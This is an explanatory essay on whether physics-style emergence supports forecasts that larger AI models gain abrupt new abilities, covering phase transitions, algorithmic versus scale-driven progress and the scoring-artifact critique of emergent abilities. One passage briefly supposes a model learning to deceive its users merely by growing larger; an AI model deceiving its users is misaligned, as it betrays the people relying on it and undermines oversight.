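When water is heated until it boils, its temperature changes while the number of molecules stays enormous. In claims about AI, scale is what changes. Havlík defends emergence in networks, but he objects that physical discontinuities depend on a critical parameter such as temperature, and that the huge number of particles is only a precondition. Krakauer and colleagues add that temperature is a single number, while "scale" stands for billions of weights or tokens that depend on one another.

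Anderson does compare molecules of increasing size, but their behavior changes gradually, as it does in small magnets, with no threshold at a particular number of parts. The physics in the essay therefore gives no reason to expect a sudden change as a system grows.

Size can still produce a sharp change if the task determines how large the system must be. McKenzie describes a network that the physicist John Hopfield proposed in 1982, which is essentially an Ising model whose interactions depend on the memories stored in it. Given a damaged version of a memory, the network settles into the complete one. It can store about 0.14 memories per neuron, and beyond that its output bears no relation to the input. Storing 140 memories therefore takes about 1,000 neurons. With 900, the ratio is 0.156 and recall breaks down. Adding neurons can thus take the network through a true phase transition, although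 the transition is strictly sharp only when the numbers of neurons and memories both go to infinity. Language models might have similar thresholds, but to find one, researchers would need a measure of how much a task demands, like the number of memories here.

Applying the argument to trained networks would also require an order parameter, a quantity like magnetisation that is zero in one phase and nonzero in the other. McKenzie says that finding the right one in physics often takes brilliant insight and has led to Nobel Prizes. For language models, researchers have not agreed on any measure that shows a clear discontinuity, and whether a test score jumps can depend on how they score the test.

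Trained networks have at least one phase transition of the kind found in physics. Pesce, He and Caldarelli (2026), in *Phase Transitions in Neural Networks Pruning*, removed the smallest weights from deep networks, retraining the networks as they went. Performance held up and then collapsed, in a pattern that matches a continuous phase transition, like the magnet's at Tc. The control parameter was how densely connected the network remained. A large network with most of its connections removed differs from a small one trained from scratch, so the result is little evidence of what happens as developers build larger models.

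Groups of AI agents match Anderson's setting more closely, since they consist of many copies of one part and the number of copies can vary. NERDS (2026), a research group at the IT University of Copenhagen, describes experiments by Flint, Aiello and colleagues with populations of agents built from the same language model. In each round, randomly paired agents each chose a word from a shared pool and earned a reward if they matched. Each agent was shown only its own recent rounds and was not told that it belonged to a group. Some populations settled on a word that their members disfavoured when asked individually. For every model and pair of words, the outcome became more predictable as the population grew, until it was practically certain. The population size at which this happened ranged from two agents to around ten thousand. The magnet behaves similarly, since a field too weak to set the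 direction of a hundred spins can set the direction of a speck of iron. The experiments are good evidence about whether Anderson's slogan applies to groups of models, but not about whether a single model will do new things when it is made larger.

### A shorter description that still predicts

Krakauer and colleagues find their own requirement for emergence, a short description in large-scale variables, in Anderson's title, where they take "different" to refer to the new variables and the rules that connect them. Such a description "screens off" the details: to someone who knows the large-scale variables, the small-scale ones add little. Economists, for example, can forecast a recession, imperfectly, from share prices, interest rates and unemployment, without following every household. The term "emergence" typically applies, they say, when at least some of five conditions hold:

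- Scaling: adding generic parts produces a new internal organisation that has a short description.
- Criticality: a rapid or discontinuous change, such as a phase transition, produces such an organisation.
- Compression: the system forms compressed internal representations and works better by using them.
- Novel bases: the system finds a small "alphabet" of elements in which it can encode the regularities in its data.
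- Generalization: abilities gained on one task help with different tasks.

The list mixes two kinds of short description. Scaling and criticality are about how scientists describe the system, while compression and novel bases are about how the system represents its data. When a network relies on its internal representation, that representation serves as both kinds, because researchers can use it to predict what the network will do and ignore the weights.

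A jump in a test score, such as the rise from 8 to 80 percent on three-digit addition between models of 13 and 175 billion parameters, doesn't meet this standard because it doesn't show whether anything inside the network reorganised. Krakauer and colleagues compare it to a program that starts working only when the programmer adds the last control loop. Performance leaps, but they don't consider the result emergent. They also reject double descent, in which a model's error on new data falls, rises and falls again as the model grows, as evidence of emergence, because it can also occur in simple linear regression.

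Krakauer and colleagues find more promise in studies of a network's internal structure. Guth and Ménard, in a study still in preparation in 2025, found that the statistical pattern of an image network's weights changed from an exponential to a scale-free form at the point where the error peaked in double descent. Krakauer and colleagues accept this as an emergent capability because a new internal structure came with better performance. They treat a study of how a language model acquires syntax as another candidate.

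Krakauer and colleagues' best-known example is OthelloGPT, a small network trained only on lists of legal moves in the board game Othello. Researchers found that it had formed an internal representation of the board, which was not in its training data. This looks like compression, but Krakauer and colleagues remain cautious because a later study described the representation as a "bag of heuristics" and because they consider the evidence that the network depends on it weak. The result also didn't come from making the network larger, so it could count as emergence without supporting any claim about scale.

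This is a good test of whether a network has reorganised itself, but Steinhardt's forecast can be right even if most new abilities fail the test. Krakauer and colleagues admit that nobody knows in advance which tasks require a new internal structure and which need only greater size ("more is more"). If a model learned to deceive its users because of size alone, that ability would not count as emergent in their sense, but its developers would have the same problem.

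Their distinction between emergent capability and emergent intelligence also sets no limit on what larger models will be able to do. They reserve "intelligence" for doing more with less, as when a physicist uses the inverse square law for both gravity and electricity. By this definition, a calculator has many capabilities but no intelligence, and in 2025 they placed language models nearer to the calculator. But they also expected many of the models' capabilities to exceed human ones.

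### Broader definitions

Havlík rejects any definition that depends on the shape of a graph. If people had only ever built large models, he argues, those models would have all the same abilities, but the usual definition would not count them as emergent because there would be no small models that lacked them. He calls an ability emergent because it belongs to the whole network and not to any single neuron. That makes the word easy to defend for language models, but comparing a whole with its parts gives no reason to expect new abilities in larger models.

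McKenzie also accepts language models as a case of emergence, but for them he switches to Steinhardt's usage and counts an ability as novel if small models lack it. He isn't surprised that the models' designers failed to foresee these abilities, since physicists understand materials far better than anyone understands networks, yet they have found most new states of matter by luck. This is a sensible use of the physics, as evidence of how often experts miss things. But that evidence comes mostly from attempts to work up from microscopic laws, and a forecaster who can measure a series of smaller models has a better chance of predicting a larger one.

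*A Limit Theory of Foundation Models* (Shu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) defines the emergence of intelligence mathematically. It treats a model's performance as a function E(N, P, K) of the amount of training data N, the number of parameters P and the number of training steps K. Intelligence emerges, by this definition, if E approaches a limit as all three go to infinity. A scaling law is then the rate at which E approaches that limit. The paper finds that this rate is exponential in training steps and follows a power law in data and parameters.

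To find out when the limit exists, Shu and colleagues treat a network as a stack of blocks, each of which transforms the output of the block below, and let the stack grow infinitely deep while its width stays finite. The result depends mostly on how much each block stretches the distance between two inputs. If every block doubled it, ten blocks would multiply it by about a thousand, and an infinite stack would not converge. If every block halved it, all inputs would end up at the same output. Shu and colleagues find that emergence occurs only when the long-run factor is exactly one. The blocks must also converge quickly enough towards a single operation. They conclude that networks built from GPT-2's layers meet these conditions but networks built from GPT-1's do not.

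This may help engineers design deep networks that stay stable, but it is close to the opposite of Steinhardt's idea. If performance approaches a limit, further growth beyond some size changes almost nothing. The definition also doesn't require good performance at the limit, so a network that guessed at random at every size would meet it. Shu and colleagues cite "More Is Different" but set aside broken symmetry because it depends on a specific material basis. In their theory, abrupt improvement appears only when the measure of performance is discrete or discontinuous.

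### Specialised units in a small language model

The physicist Ido Kanter applies broken symmetry to networks in *More is different in AI* (2026), published in *Physica A*. Bar-Ilan University's announcement of the study, *What Can Physics Teach Us About AI?* (2026), says that AI is powerful because its parts learn to specialise and cooperate, not just because it is big. Kanter argues that in an ordered magnet, watching a single spin for long enough reveals the state of the whole, so watching more spins adds no information. In a spin glass, a magnet with disordered interactions, even many spins reveal nothing about the overall equilibrium. He calls both cases "more is the same". In a trained network, he argues, a single unit already carries some information about the task, and additional units carry more.

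*Single-Nodal Spontaneous Symmetry Breaking in NLP Models* (Rosner, Gross and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments of this kind from Kanter's group. They used BERT-6, a six-layer model that fills in missing words. Each layer has twelve attention heads, which combine information from different positions in the text. The experimenters trained a classifier on the output of all twelve heads in the last layer and then silenced some of them. On average, a single head correctly identified 3,507 different tokens at least once. Two heads together identified 9,867, four identified 18,061 and all twelve identified 23,188. Tested one at a time, the twelve heads identified only 13,243 different tokens between them, so almost 10,000 required more than one head.

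The twelve heads are symmetric because the design gives them all the same role and training doesn't assign particular words to particular heads. They specialise because they start with different random weights. If they started with identical weights and training involved no randomness, they would remain identical, and the layer would in effect have a single head.

But Rosner and colleagues varied the number of heads they read from one trained model, not the size of the model. Four heads trained without the other eight would have specialised differently, and might well have performed better than four taken from a trained set of twelve. The link to Anderson is also weaker than the shared vocabulary suggests. In his account, large numbers make a broken symmetry last, because a small molecule flips back and a crystal cannot. Rosner and colleagues find specialisation even in a single unit of a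 small network, which is an interesting result about training but does not depend on large numbers as Anderson's argument does.

Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, help explain why the two cases look so different. They want to reserve "emergence" for systems with synergy, which is information that the parts carry only jointly. If someone tosses two coins, for example, you have to see both to know whether they match. The opposite of synergy is redundancy, where several parts carry the same information. Cloned or perfectly synchronised parts can provide only redundancy. In a fully magnetised block, any one spin shows which way the others point, so the simplest kind of order in physics is redundant by this measure.

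Riedl and Rosas describe work by Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues, who found synergy concentrated in the middle layers of several families of language models. Disabling the attention heads with the most synergy harmed performance on complex tasks more than disabling redundant heads. Networks with random weights had just as many parts but no such concentration, so training must have produced it.

### Which of the four claims Anderson supports

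Anderson shows that growth can bring new properties without any new fundamental law, which makes Steinhardt's forecast reasonable. But this does not show how likely the next network is to have a new ability, because the mechanism behind Anderson's cases has no established counterpart in training. Anderson also gives no support for the claim that new abilities appear abruptly as models grow. He shows that predicting a whole from its parts is hard, but that is a different task from extending a curve measured on smaller networks.

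Anderson's case for new concepts is the part of his argument that best applies to trained networks. *Philip Warren Anderson* (2025), a memoir, quotes his statement at the end of the essay that "each level can require a whole new conceptual structure". This claim doesn't depend on identical particles, energy or infinite size. It fits networks well because researchers can read every weight in a model and still not know how it does something. Interpretability research, which studies what happens inside trained networks, is largely a search for the missing concepts. It has found some, such as OthelloGPT's internal representation of the board and learned circuits for particular skills.

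It is much less clear whether these will add up to a short description of a whole language model. Krakauer and colleagues quote researchers at the AI company Anthropic, who found that a faithful account of their model's mechanisms apparently needed "an overwhelmingly large causal graph" rather than a short description, even in simple contexts. The scaling law is currently the closest thing to an effective theory of such models, but it predicts only the loss.

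Anderson's best point, that larger systems require new concepts, does not necessarily help Steinhardt's case against extrapolation. If interpretability researchers found an internal variable that drives some ability, they could measure it in small models and follow it as the models grew. Extrapolation would then be more useful, because forecasters would have a trend that tracks the ability itself.

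## Precedents in machine learning and in other sciences

Steinhardt's forecast depends mainly on precedent because the physics supports it so weakly. He drew on four changes from the history of machine learning and a longer list of cases from other sciences.

### Four changes in machine learning

The earliest change is the rise of learning from data, which Steinhardt dates to about 1995. Researchers had discussed it since the 1950s, and Warren Weaver had suggested statistical translation in 1949, but IBM published its first statistical translation model only in 1988. Steinhardt links the delay to the price of storage. In 2021 dollars, a gigabyte cost more than $100,000 in 1981 and about $9,000 in 1990. IBM's model learned from 2.87 million sentences of the Hansard, the record of Canadian parliamentary debates, which would have been hard to use before the 1980s. Storing even MNIST, a small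 collection of handwritten digits, would have cost $4,000 in 1981, compared with a few dollars when it came out in 1998. IBM's researchers blamed the delay on weak computers and a shortage of machine-readable text.

Steinhardt dates the arrival of deep networks, which have many layers, to around 2015. Researchers in 1990 could not have experimented with a network as large as AlexNet, which won an image-recognition contest in 2012, or with ImageNet, the set of photographs it learned from. Deep networks tend to do worse than simpler methods when data and computation are scarce, and far better when both are plentiful. In translation, much of the earlier engineering became useless as engineers replaced systems built on hand-designed features with networks that learned their own, and later adapted a general language model instead.

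The change in 2020 was few-shot learning. A user writes a few solved examples into the prompt, such as three English sentences with their French translations, and the model translates a new sentence without any change to its weights. OpenAI's GPT-2 showed some of this ability and GPT-3 showed much more, although OpenAI had trained both only to predict text.

Steinhardt's evidence is a curve of translation scores for the GPT-3 models, which OpenAI trained in several sizes. The score rose from 5 to 25 between 100 million and 400 million parameters. This score, called BLEU, runs from 0 to 100 and measures how closely a machine's translation matches a human one. It is calculated by finding the percentages of the machine's single words, pairs, triples and runs of four words that also occur in the human version, multiplying the four percentages together and taking the fourth root. Translations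 that are too short lose points. Percentages of 30, 8, 2.5 and 1 give a score of 5, and percentages of 60, 32, 18 and 11 give 25.

GPT-2's curve was less steep. Steinhardt notes that the size at which an ability appears can vary with the training data. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) propose tracking training loss instead of parameter count, partly because smaller models can also do well on supposedly emergent tasks.

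In 2021, Power and colleagues described grokking, a sudden improvement late in training. They trained small networks on artificial mathematical data. After 1,000 steps, the networks answered every training example correctly but got almost every new example wrong. Their accuracy on new examples began to rise sharply after about 100,000 steps, when the training loss was already small, and was nearly perfect by a million steps.

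### How much four cases can show

In *More Is Different for AI*, Steinhardt attributes such changes to increases in the scale of machine-learning systems. This fits few-shot learning, which is an ability of a model. In the storage and deep-network examples, however, cheaper hardware let researchers use methods that had been too expensive, and practice across a whole field changed over many years. Grokking occurs during the training of a single network, while the network and its data stay the same size. Steinhardt calls all four changes phase transitions. He reserves that term for sharp changes, but learning from data took a decade or more to spread.

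The storage case also had a smooth trend behind it. The two prices imply a fall of about 23 percent a year, and anyone in 1985 could have projected when a large collection of text would become affordable. It was harder to foresee that learning from the text would work better than writing rules by hand. Weaver had suggested the approach nearly forty years before IBM's model, so this development was foreseeable, though he did not get the idea by extrapolating a trend.

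Steinhardt infers that trends will break more and more often, since the gaps between the changes shrink from twenty years to five years to one. This is doubtful because the dates belong to such different kinds of event. A field needs years to change its methods, whereas an experimenter can find a strange training curve in a week. Only two of the changes are shifts in the field, and the single gap between them cannot show whether such shifts are becoming more frequent.

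The two most recent cases also come from the two years before he wrote, which fits the recency effects he conceded. He predicted that a carefully chosen list would support him too, and he offered to bet on further phase transitions. He had left several less clear cases out of his count. For example, the game-playing program AlphaZero picked up many chess concepts at around 32,000 training steps, and training models to follow instructions hurt small models but helped large ones. These findings also date from around 2021, so adding them would make the acceleration appear stronger but no more trustworthy.

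A bigger problem is that the list contains only increases in scale that mattered. A proper count would include periods like the year Lee (2024) described in *It's the end of pretraining as we know it*, when leading laboratories released surprisingly strong small models but no bigger models that were dramatically better than the best existing ones.

### Uranium and the multiplication of neutrons

Uranium is the sharpest of Steinhardt's examples from other sciences. A neutron that splits a uranium nucleus releases two or three more, and these can split other nuclei or escape through the surface. A larger lump has less surface for its volume, so a smaller share of the neutrons escapes. If each neutron leads to k new ones on average, then after g generations a starting population N₀ has become

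N = N₀ · k^g

After a hundred generations, the neutron population falls to 0.6 percent of its starting size if k is 0.95, and grows to about 130 times that size if k is 1.05. A modest difference in the lump can produce this change in k. If each neutron would produce 1.5 new ones when none escaped, k is about 0.95 when 37 percent escape and 1.05 when 30 percent do.

Each nucleus behaves the same way in the larger lump, and k rises smoothly as the lump grows. The outcome changes abruptly because each generation of fission multiplies the number of neutrons by k, so the reaction dies out if k is below one and grows if k is above one. A small quantitative increase can therefore produce a different kind of outcome.

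The onset of a chain reaction is a poor example of an unpredictable outcome, though. If a steady source feeds neutrons into a lump with k below one, the population settles at 1 + k + k² + …, or 1/(1 − k), times what the source supplies in one generation. That multiple is 20 at k = 0.95 and 100 at k = 0.99. Its reciprocal falls towards zero as the lump approaches the critical size, so a physicist can plot the reciprocal and extrapolate to find that size. Enrico Fermi's team did this in Chicago in 1942, when they built the first reactor layer by layer and forecast the layer at which the reaction would sustain itself. Someone waiting for visible heat would have had no warning. Fermi knew which quantity to measure, but nobody has yet found an equivalent of k for most abilities of language models.

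### Size and design in living things

Adding more of the same uranium, packed the same way, is enough to cause a chain reaction. In most of Steinhardt's other cases, size makes something possible but does not cause it.

DNA stores information in a sequence of four chemical bases, so a strand of n positions can have 4^n different sequences. Ten positions allow about a million sequences, and a hundred allow about 10^60. Steinhardt is plainly right that small molecules have too few states to encode a genome. But the instructions in the human genome came from evolution. A random strand of the same length has the same capacity and contains no instructions for building anything.

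Haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood, has four binding sites, and once oxygen occupies one, the others bind it more readily. By a common approximation, the protein is 97 percent full in the lungs and 32 percent full in hard-working muscle, where the oxygen pressure is about a fifth as high, so it delivers about two thirds of its capacity. If the sites acted independently, it could deliver at most 38 percent over the same range of pressures, however tightly they held the oxygen. Steinhardt says a small molecule could not have such a response. But four separate proteins with one site each, which together contain about as much material as one haemoglobin, don't have it either.

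Eyes also need a minimum size. Fruit flies, whose eyes have 16,000 cells according to Steinhardt, can barely detect objects. Sharper eyes allow new behaviour. Birds, for example, see and avoid the patterns that spiders put in their webs, while insects do not notice them. Ant colonies look more like uranium, since a few ants wander about and starve but a large number sustain themselves. But this depends on ants having evolved to live together, and no number of houseflies would form a colony.

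Operating systems, the programs that manage a computer's other programs, appeared only once computers were fast. When each job took a long time, people could decide by hand what to run next. Faster machines made this impractical and had capacity to spare for automating it, but programmers still had to write the software. In economics, Ford needed a large market for mass production to be profitable, but also needed a way to organise the factory.

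Steinhardt considers biology the closest comparison for machine learning. He thinks people make too much of the likeness between artificial and biological neurons, and gives other reasons:

- A complex process of optimisation shapes the things that each field studies: evolution for organisms, and training for networks.
- The parts are simple and well understood, but the whole is hard to understand because optimisation has combined them in complicated ways.
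- Both fields benefit from tools that improve exponentially, with cheaper computation in one and cheaper DNA sequencing in the other.

The first two reasons are good. Krakauer and colleagues likewise group organisms with language models. Training also partly answers the objection that size needs a design. When developers make a network larger, they train it again, and training can find an arrangement of weights that a smaller network had no room for. Nobody has to design that arrangement, just as nobody designed haemoglobin. The third reason is weaker, because cheap sequencing helps biologists study organisms but does not make them larger.

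Steinhardt also considered economics, where people and firms form complex systems but researchers can seldom run controlled experiments. Experiments on neural networks are even easier than those in biology or physics, so he expected machine-learning researchers to find the kind of regularities that economists struggle to establish.

The comparison with biology is still imperfect, because evolution changed the plan of the organism along with its size, whereas researchers who plot test scores against parameters normally keep the network's design fixed. A closer parallel would be a larger organ built to the same plan. Steinhardt offers the human brain as an example, saying it is plausible that it differs from other primates' brains mainly in having more neurons. But an elephant's brain has about three times as many neurons as a human's, most of them in the cerebellum, so the number of neurons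 alone does not determine what a brain can do.

### New behaviour since 2022

Three changes in machine learning since Steinhardt made his list are good candidates for addition to it. In January 2022, the month of his post, researchers at Google reported that language models solved more reasoning problems when the examples in the prompt showed the intermediate steps, a technique called chain-of-thought prompting. The same weights did better with a different prompt and no further training. The technique helped only larger models, whose steps were good enough to build on, so the improvement required both scale and method.

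Developers then began to train models to reason in this way using reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, was the first well-known reasoning model, meaning a model that writes a long chain of thought before it answers. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, notes that the loss from the first stage of training does not depend on this later stage. A laboratory could therefore forecast that loss perfectly and learn nothing about what reinforcement learning would add.

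One comparison suggests how much the method mattered. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single scale of capability. GPT-4.5, which OpenAI introduced in February 2025 as its largest model at the time, scores 2.09, well above the earlier GPT-4o's 1.77. But o1-mini, a small reasoning model released five months before GPT-4.5, scores 2.16 at its higher setting. Many of the benchmarks test mathematics and reasoning, which favours reasoning models.

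Ho and colleagues found that the best models also began improving faster, gaining 0.35 units a year before April 2024 and 0.69 afterwards. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports nearly the same acceleration and says that it roughly coincides with the rise of reasoning models. However, the estimated break came five months before o1. Ho and colleagues also tested their detection method on artificial data with no acceleration, and it wrongly reported one 38 percent of the time.

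Models from different companies sped up at different times, which strengthens the case that a change in method was responsible. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (nostalgebraist, 2024), a thread that its pseudonymous writer was still adding to in late 2026, separates the trend by laboratory. OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, and Anthropic's sped up by a similar amount only in late 2025. The writer suggests that both companies sped up when they adopted large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning, which Anthropic did later. If reaching a certain model size had caused the change, it is not obvious why two leading laboratories would have seen it more than a year apart. The timing alone cannot rule out that Anthropic's models sped up because AI systems had begun to accelerate its research.

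Reinforcement learning also opened a new way to use scale. In *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, Tillman (2026) thinks that long chains of thought probably caused the faster progress, and notes that some models keep improving when given more computation for a task than they used on any task in training.

The most visible change is the arrival of agents, systems that carry out long tasks by using tools, checking the results and sometimes delegating work to copies of themselves. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced a measure for them, the time people typically need for tasks that a model completes in half its attempts. The newsletter Understanding AI gives about two seconds for GPT-2 and about three hours for GPT-5. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview. By November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model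 capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) put the best public models at up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks.

Going from two seconds to a day's work is surely a qualitative change, but a gradual one, with many models in between. It is also hard to tell how much of the change is due to the models. AI as Normal Technology, another newsletter, examined Google's account of an operating system that a few dozen agents built for about $900, reportedly from a single prompt. Google disclosed in its post that the prompt grew to many thousands of lines. The newsletter argues that, without more detail, nobody can tell whether the success came from a better model or from more effort put into prompting.

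### How much came from scale

For the field as a whole, the question has rough numerical answers. In an early estimate for the deep-network era on Steinhardt's list, *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) found that matching AlexNet took 44 times less computation in 2019 than in 2012. Hardware became about 11 times more efficient over the same period, so the combined gain was nearly 500-fold, with better algorithms contributing the larger part. But this measures how efficiently researchers could reproduce an old ability, and does little to explain what made new ones possible.

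Ho and colleagues developed a way to separate the two causes at the frontier. They assume that a model's capability C depends on the computation F used to train it:

C = k · log F + b

Here k is the gain from more computation, unrelated to the k of the uranium example, and b is the quality of the algorithms and data. The researchers estimated k from families of models that one company had trained in several sizes by the same recipe, so that b should not vary within a family. They also calculated how fast b rose among the leading models. Their central estimates are 0.168 for k and 0.297 a year for the rise in b. The computation needed to reach a given capability therefore falls each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six.

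The same numbers can be used to estimate roughly how much of the progress came from scale and how much from better methods. If training computation grows fivefold a year, it adds 0.168 × log 5, or 0.27 units, and better methods add 0.30. The total is close to the 0.55 units a year by which the best models improved, so scale and methods contributed about equally. This split is sensitive to k, which comes from only three families of Meta's LLaMA models. Methods account for about two thirds of the progress using the lowest k of the three, and a little under half using the highest. Ho and colleagues' full range for the yearly saving is also wide, from 1 to 50 times.

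Other estimates vary as widely. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) cites about threefold a year for 2012 to 2023 and calculates 16- to 60-fold a year for 2023 to 2025. The higher figures include post-training, and they track the cheapest model to reach a level that others may already have reached. Matching an existing level can be easier than reaching it first, because a developer can train on a stronger model's output. *My picture of the present in AI* gives a guess that algorithms account for 60 to 80 percent of overall progress.

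Kaplan, a leading author of the 2020 work on scaling laws and now Anthropic's chief science officer, writes that algorithmic progress has dominated the recent growth in capabilities. He adds that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. He is in a position to know, but *AI變強不必一味堆晶片！Anthropic揭Claude進步關鍵在演算法* (2026), an article in the Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報, notes that Anthropic published no breakdown of which methods brought which gains.

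The word "most" also allows for exceptions among the largest models. Replying to backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*, Vladimir Nesov wrote that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, may have used more than 10^26 operations. *AI 162 visions of Mythos* quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford, who thought before Mythos was released that it was probably a larger model with similar later training. If he was right, scale contributed a good deal to one of the biggest advances of 2026.

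There may be no exact way to divide credit for progress between new methods and added computation, because many methods work better at larger scale. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates this with invented numbers for a technique that uses only part of a network at a time. The technique makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10^20 operations and 4 times as efficient at 10^25. If a laboratory adopts it and also increases its computation from 10^20 to 10^25 operations, the technique is credited with a factor of 1.1 if it is counted first and a factor of 4 if the computation is counted first. Both orders are valid and give the same total.

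Real cases follow this pattern. According to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, has an advantage over its predecessor that grows with scale. Steinhardt describes deep networks as performing worse than simpler methods when resources are scarce and better when they are plentiful.

Data complicates the division further. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models on combinations of public recipes and public data collections from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient. The data had improved in quality as well as quantity, because researchers had learned to filter it. Patel and Han warn against concluding that work on models mattered little, because its main contribution was to keep larger training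 runs from breaking down or becoming too slow. Their experiments stopped at 10^19 operations, one ten-millionth of the level Kaplan mentions, and they suspect that careful filtering matters less for large models.

Finding better methods also takes computation. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) models the rate of progress as proportional to the product of research labour to the power 0.55 and experimental computation to the power 0.45. In this model, doubling the computation with the same number of researchers raises the rate by 37 percent. Kaplan similarly calls computation "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. This differs from Steinhardt's kind of scale because the laboratory can grow without the finished model growing.

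Since 2022, Steinhardt's forecast of qualitative change has held up better than his explanation of it. Reasoning models and agents do new kinds of things, but developers built them by combining larger systems with new methods, so they are not pure cases of emergence in his sense. This is still a concern for safety researchers, because a method that does almost nothing in a small model and a great deal in a large one will look unimportant in the small-scale experiments that can be run first.

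## How test scores change with model size

Researchers can give the same test to models of many sizes and plot the scores, which checks Steinhardt's forecast more directly than looking for precedents does. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) collected such curves five months after Steinhardt's post. The paper starts from his definition of emergence, which it traces to Anderson, and narrows it for language models.

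### Abilities that small models lack

Under the narrower definition, an ability is emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. Scores stay close to the level of random guessing until models reach a certain size, then rise well above it. Wei and colleagues concluded that nobody could predict such an ability simply by extending the scores of smaller models. Steinhardt's definition also covers gradual changes, for which smaller models' scores show a trend that can be extended.

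Wei and colleagues gathered published results for five families of models and plotted the scores against training computation. One of the tests was MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. Models with about 10 billion parameters or fewer did no better on it than guessing, but models with 70 to 280 billion did much better.

Experts failed to foresee how scale would affect scores on Word in Context, a test of whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, did no better than chance. Its developers thought the design or the training objective might be the cause, and suggested trying a different kind of network of similar size. Google's PaLM later beat chance with 540 billion parameters and without the redesign.

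The best-known example is the addition of three-digit numbers. Krakauer and colleagues give the scores as 1 percent correct with 6 billion parameters, 8 percent with 13 billion and 80 percent with 175 billion. The largest jump comes when the number of parameters increases more than 13-fold, with no score in between, so these results can't show whether the ability arrived suddenly at some size or improved steadily.

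Factors other than size also affected scores. On 14 tasks from BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, a PaLM model with 62 billion parameters scored above chance while larger models from two other families did not. Wei and colleagues suggest that better training data and differences in design may explain this. The size at which an ability appears therefore depends on the model family and the date, and later developers may reach the same ability with a smaller model.

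### How scoring can turn a slope into a jump

Wei and colleagues had noticed that some of the jumps they reported in test scores might result from how the tests were scored. On six BIG-Bench tasks, the models' loss on the correct answers was already falling at sizes where the scores were still flat. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo developed this observation into a full explanation and tested it in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023).

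Their model starts from the assumption that the loss on each token of an answer falls smoothly, as a power law in the number of parameters N. The loss is minus the logarithm of the correct token's probability, p, so

p = e^(−(N/c)^(−a))

where c and a are positive constants. It rises smoothly towards one as N grows. Many tests, however, give credit only if the whole answer matches the correct one, which is called exact match. If an answer has n tokens and errors at different tokens are independent, the score is roughly

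exact match = p^n

For an answer of ten tokens this gives:

| Tokens right | Whole answers right | Wrong tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | 5 |
| 70% | 2.8% | 3 |
| 90% | 35% | 1 |
| 97% | 74% | 0.3 |

The number of wrong tokens falls steadily, while the exact-match score hardly moves and then rises sharply. A forecaster who had tested only the models in the first two rows and extended their exact-match scores in a straight line would predict between 5 and 6 percent for the next model. Extending the per-token accuracy in the same way gives 90 percent, and raising that to the tenth power gives the correct exact-match score of 35 percent.

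If the three digits of the answer are treated as independent, the same arithmetic converts three-digit addition scores of 1, 8 and 80 percent into per-digit accuracies of 22, 43 and 93 percent. The exact-match score rises by about 6 points per doubling of parameters over the first interval and 19 over the second, so its growth seems to accelerate. Per-digit accuracy rises by about 19 points per doubling and then 13, so its growth slows.

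Errors are not independent, as Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge. A model that fails to carry a one may get several digits wrong at once. If one wrong token in a ten-token answer always meant that all ten were wrong, a model that got 90 percent of its tokens right would also get 90 percent of its answers right, not the 35 percent that the formula predicts. The formula therefore explains the shape of the curve better than its exact height.

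A small test makes the jump look even sharper, because it is easy to mistake a model that rarely succeeds for one that can't do the task at all. A model in the first row of the table gets about one answer in a thousand completely right. It will score zero nine times out of ten on a test of 100 questions, and more than a third of the time on a test of 1,000. On 10,000 questions it would probably get about ten right.

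Schaeffer and colleagues tested four GPT-3 models, with between 350 million and 175 billion parameters, on multiplying pairs of two-digit numbers and adding pairs of four-digit numbers. Under exact match, scores on answers of four or five digits rose abruptly with model size. They then scored the same outputs by token edit distance, which counts the tokens to add, delete or replace to correct an answer. On this measure, the models improved smoothly with size. When they generated more test questions, even the smallest model beat chance under exact match.

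"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" analysed published BIG-Bench results because most models with claimed emergent abilities could not be queried. More than 92 percent of the abilities that Wei had labelled emergent appeared under one of two scores, exact match or multiple-choice grade. Multiple-choice grade gives one point only if the model puts the most probability on the right option. The significance of the 92 percent figure depends on what share of all BIG-Bench tasks use those two scores, which are natural choices for questions with a single right answer.

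Rescoring Google's LaMDA models gives better evidence because the tasks and models stayed the same. LaMDA's scores had jumped with model size on several multiple-choice tasks, but the jumps disappeared under the Brier score, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the correct answers. On a question with two options, the multiple-choice grade goes from zero to one when the probability of the right answer passes 50 percent, while the Brier score changes only slightly.

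Zhao describes the general case as a hidden score that rises smoothly with scale and a test that measures only how often the score exceeds a threshold. A single multiple-choice question switches suddenly from wrong to right, but the total score on a test with many questions rises smoothly unless many of them switch at about the same model size. All-or-nothing scoring therefore explains jumps more completely for long answers than for multiple-choice exams.

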